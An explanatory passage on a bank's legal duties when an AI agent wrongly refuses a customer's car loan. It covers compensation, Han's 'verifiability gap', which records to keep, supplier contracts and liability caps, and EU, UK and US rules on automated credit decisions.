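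Suppose the reviewer confirms the refusal without reading the file. Nadia needs the car for work, so she borrows from another lender at £265 a month and complains to the bank. The bank has up to eight weeks to give its final response. If the response doesn't satisfy her, she can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The Ombudsman's decision binds the bank if she accepts it. The Ombudsman usually lets a lender choose its own criteria, but it can consider whether the lender applied them fairly, and here the bank misapplied its own rule.

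Reversing the decision now would help her little, because she already has a loan. Her extra cost is £25 a month for 36 months, or £900. The bank owes her that plus £150 for distress, a total of £1,050. It must pay whether the error came from its own instructions, the model or the credit agency, though it can later try to recover the money from any other company responsible.

The FCA's complaint rules also require the bank to look for causes that several complaints share. Other customers whose loans changed hands may have received the same refusal without knowing why. The bank can find them only if it kept the figures the agent used.

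### The verifiability gap

When the bank investigates Nadia's complaint months later, the agent may no longer work as it did on the night it refused her. Han calls the resulting problem the verifiability gap. For a single decision, the gap is:

Gap = verification required − verification available

The gap is zero if the bank has all the evidence it needs. It needs more when the agent has more authority, and the amount also depends on who is checking, by what standard and how long after the decision. A gap can therefore open even if the bank changes nothing. For example, the bank might be able to reconstruct Nadia's refusal the next morning but not six months later, after the supplier has retired the model.

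Han distinguishes two kinds of evidence. An explanation has to link the refusal to the facts and rules that actually led to it, while reproduction means rebuilding the process from what the bank kept. A bank can have one without the other. It might know that Nadia failed the £200 rule but no longer have her credit file, or it might rerun the case and get the same refusal every time without knowing the reason for it.

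Keeping a fixed version of a supplier's model and logging each result are common precautions, but both leave gaps. Han argues that fixing the version doesn't preserve everything around the model, so a past decision can become impossible to recreate even though the bank has changed nothing. Logging only the result leaves out how the agent reached it. Changing which agent sees what, and in which order, can also change a decision, even if the model stays the same.

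Reproducing a decision also doesn't prove that it was sound, since an agent that refused every applicant would be repeatable too. In one of Han's studies of real credit applications, a system gave perfectly repeatable results after losing the ability to tell applicants apart.

Han's formula needs its two quantities on a common scale, which a bank would have to invent, so it is more useful as a list of questions to settle before the agent starts work. A fair objection to requiring a perfect replay of each decision is that banks never met this standard with people, since nobody can rerun a loan officer's thinking from last March. But someone can ask her about it, and her notes still make sense after a supplier updates its software. In any case, the laws on refusing credit require less than a perfect replay. They require reasons and a real chance to challenge them.

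For Nadia's loan, the bank would need roughly these records:

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Her application and credit file as the agent received them | Whether the duplicate came from the credit agency |
| The figures the agent extracted | Whether it counted the £210 twice |
| The lending rules and agent instructions in force that evening | Whether £200 was the right minimum |
| The model version, each step and each tool's response | Where in the process the error arose |
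| What the human reviewer opened, decided and had the power to change | Whether the review was meaningful |
| The letter she received | Whether the bank gave her the real reason |

The log in Singapore's SAFR framework would include only part of this, because it records the checks on an action but not everything the agent read beforehand.

The bank also has to decide how long to keep the records. The AI Act will set a minimum of six months for logs. Regulation B generally requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application records for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. In Britain, a customer can often complain to the Ombudsman up to six years after the event, so a British bank that deleted its logs after six months could lack the evidence to defend its refusals against later complaints. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the bank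 needs a reason for each item it stores.

### What a contract can pass to a supplier

Many banks depend on models from other companies. According to Lewis Silkin, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems reported in the 2026 British survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of relationships with model providers. Only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud supplier.

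A bank can transfer costs and tasks to a supplier by contract, but it keeps its duties to the customer and the regulator. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models.

| The supplier can agree to | The bank still has to |
|---|---|
| Pay for losses its errors cause, up to a cap | Compensate the customer, whether or not the supplier pays |
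| Give notice before it changes the model | Test the agent again and decide whether it may continue |
| Keep logs and hand them over | Explain the refusal |
| Keep the agent within written limits | Answer for anything it does outside them |

Mayer Brown advises banks to write the agent's authority into the contract, including exactly when it must stop and ask a person. Its example is a customer service agent that may answer account questions but may not waive fees or issue refunds. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that another law firm, Polsinelli, recommends clauses on audits, notice of changes, help with investigations and liability for unauthorised actions. These firms earn money from drafting such contracts, but without these clauses the bank may be unable to find out what happened to Nadia's application.

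A supplier's promise to pay is often worth less than it seems, because software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the bank pays the supplier 50p for each of 1,000 loan applications a day, or £182,500 a year. If 400 customers have the same problem as Nadia and each is owed £1,050, the bank owes £420,000, and the supplier would cover less than half. The supplier may pay nothing if the error came from the bank's own instructions. A small fintech will also find it harder than a large bank to negotiate better terms.

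European law puts some duties on suppliers directly. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that scores applicants for lenders may count as making the decision itself, in which case it has to answer to the applicant too. The ruling fits a credit agency with its own data and scoring method better than a company that only supplies a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a bank that turns such a model into a credit-scoring system can take on the duties of the system's provider as well as those of its user. The bank can't transfer these duties by contract to the company that built the model.

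In Britain, the Treasury can place critical suppliers under direct supervision. The Mills Review describes this as adding to each bank's own responsibility. The supervision is aimed more at outages that affect many firms than at problems with one customer's loan. American regulators have proposed replacing their guidance on suppliers with a looser version. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the new guidance would cover indemnities and subcontractors, and let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical.

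### A bar to delegation, or a set of conditions

These rules can be read as barring banks from letting agents make decisions such as refusing a loan. The Court of Justice called Article 22 a prohibition, and it applies even if no customer invokes it. The Senior Managers Regime depends on a manager being able to control what happens in her area, and the Mills Review doubts that one who only monitors an agent can easily show that she has that control. On this view, the agent can't be held accountable for the refusal, and the bank can't properly exercise the responsibility it keeps.

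The other reading is that the law sets conditions on automated decisions. Managers have always been responsible for decisions they didn't make, including thousands of loan refusals by junior staff. None of the four laws in the first table reserves every loan refusal for a person. Britain now allows most automated decisions with safeguards, and the AI Act requires human oversight but not approval of each case. American law permits automated refusals if the lender can give its reasons. Even Article 22 has exceptions, although a European bank would have to qualify for one before automating refusals.

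The second reading is closer to what the laws require, especially in Britain and the United States. But a condition that a bank can't meet has the same effect as a ban. If the bank can't say why the agent refused Nadia, or has nobody with the time and authority to reconsider, it shouldn't let the agent refuse loans, however low the agent's error rate. A small lender might be unable to meet conditions that a large one could meet with the same agent.

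Most of the conditions apply only when a decision goes against the customer. An applicant who gets her loan doesn't need reasons or an appeal, although the bank still has to check that she can afford it. A bank that lets its agent approve loans and leaves refusals to staff can therefore avoid much of the legal burden, provided the staff really make those decisions.
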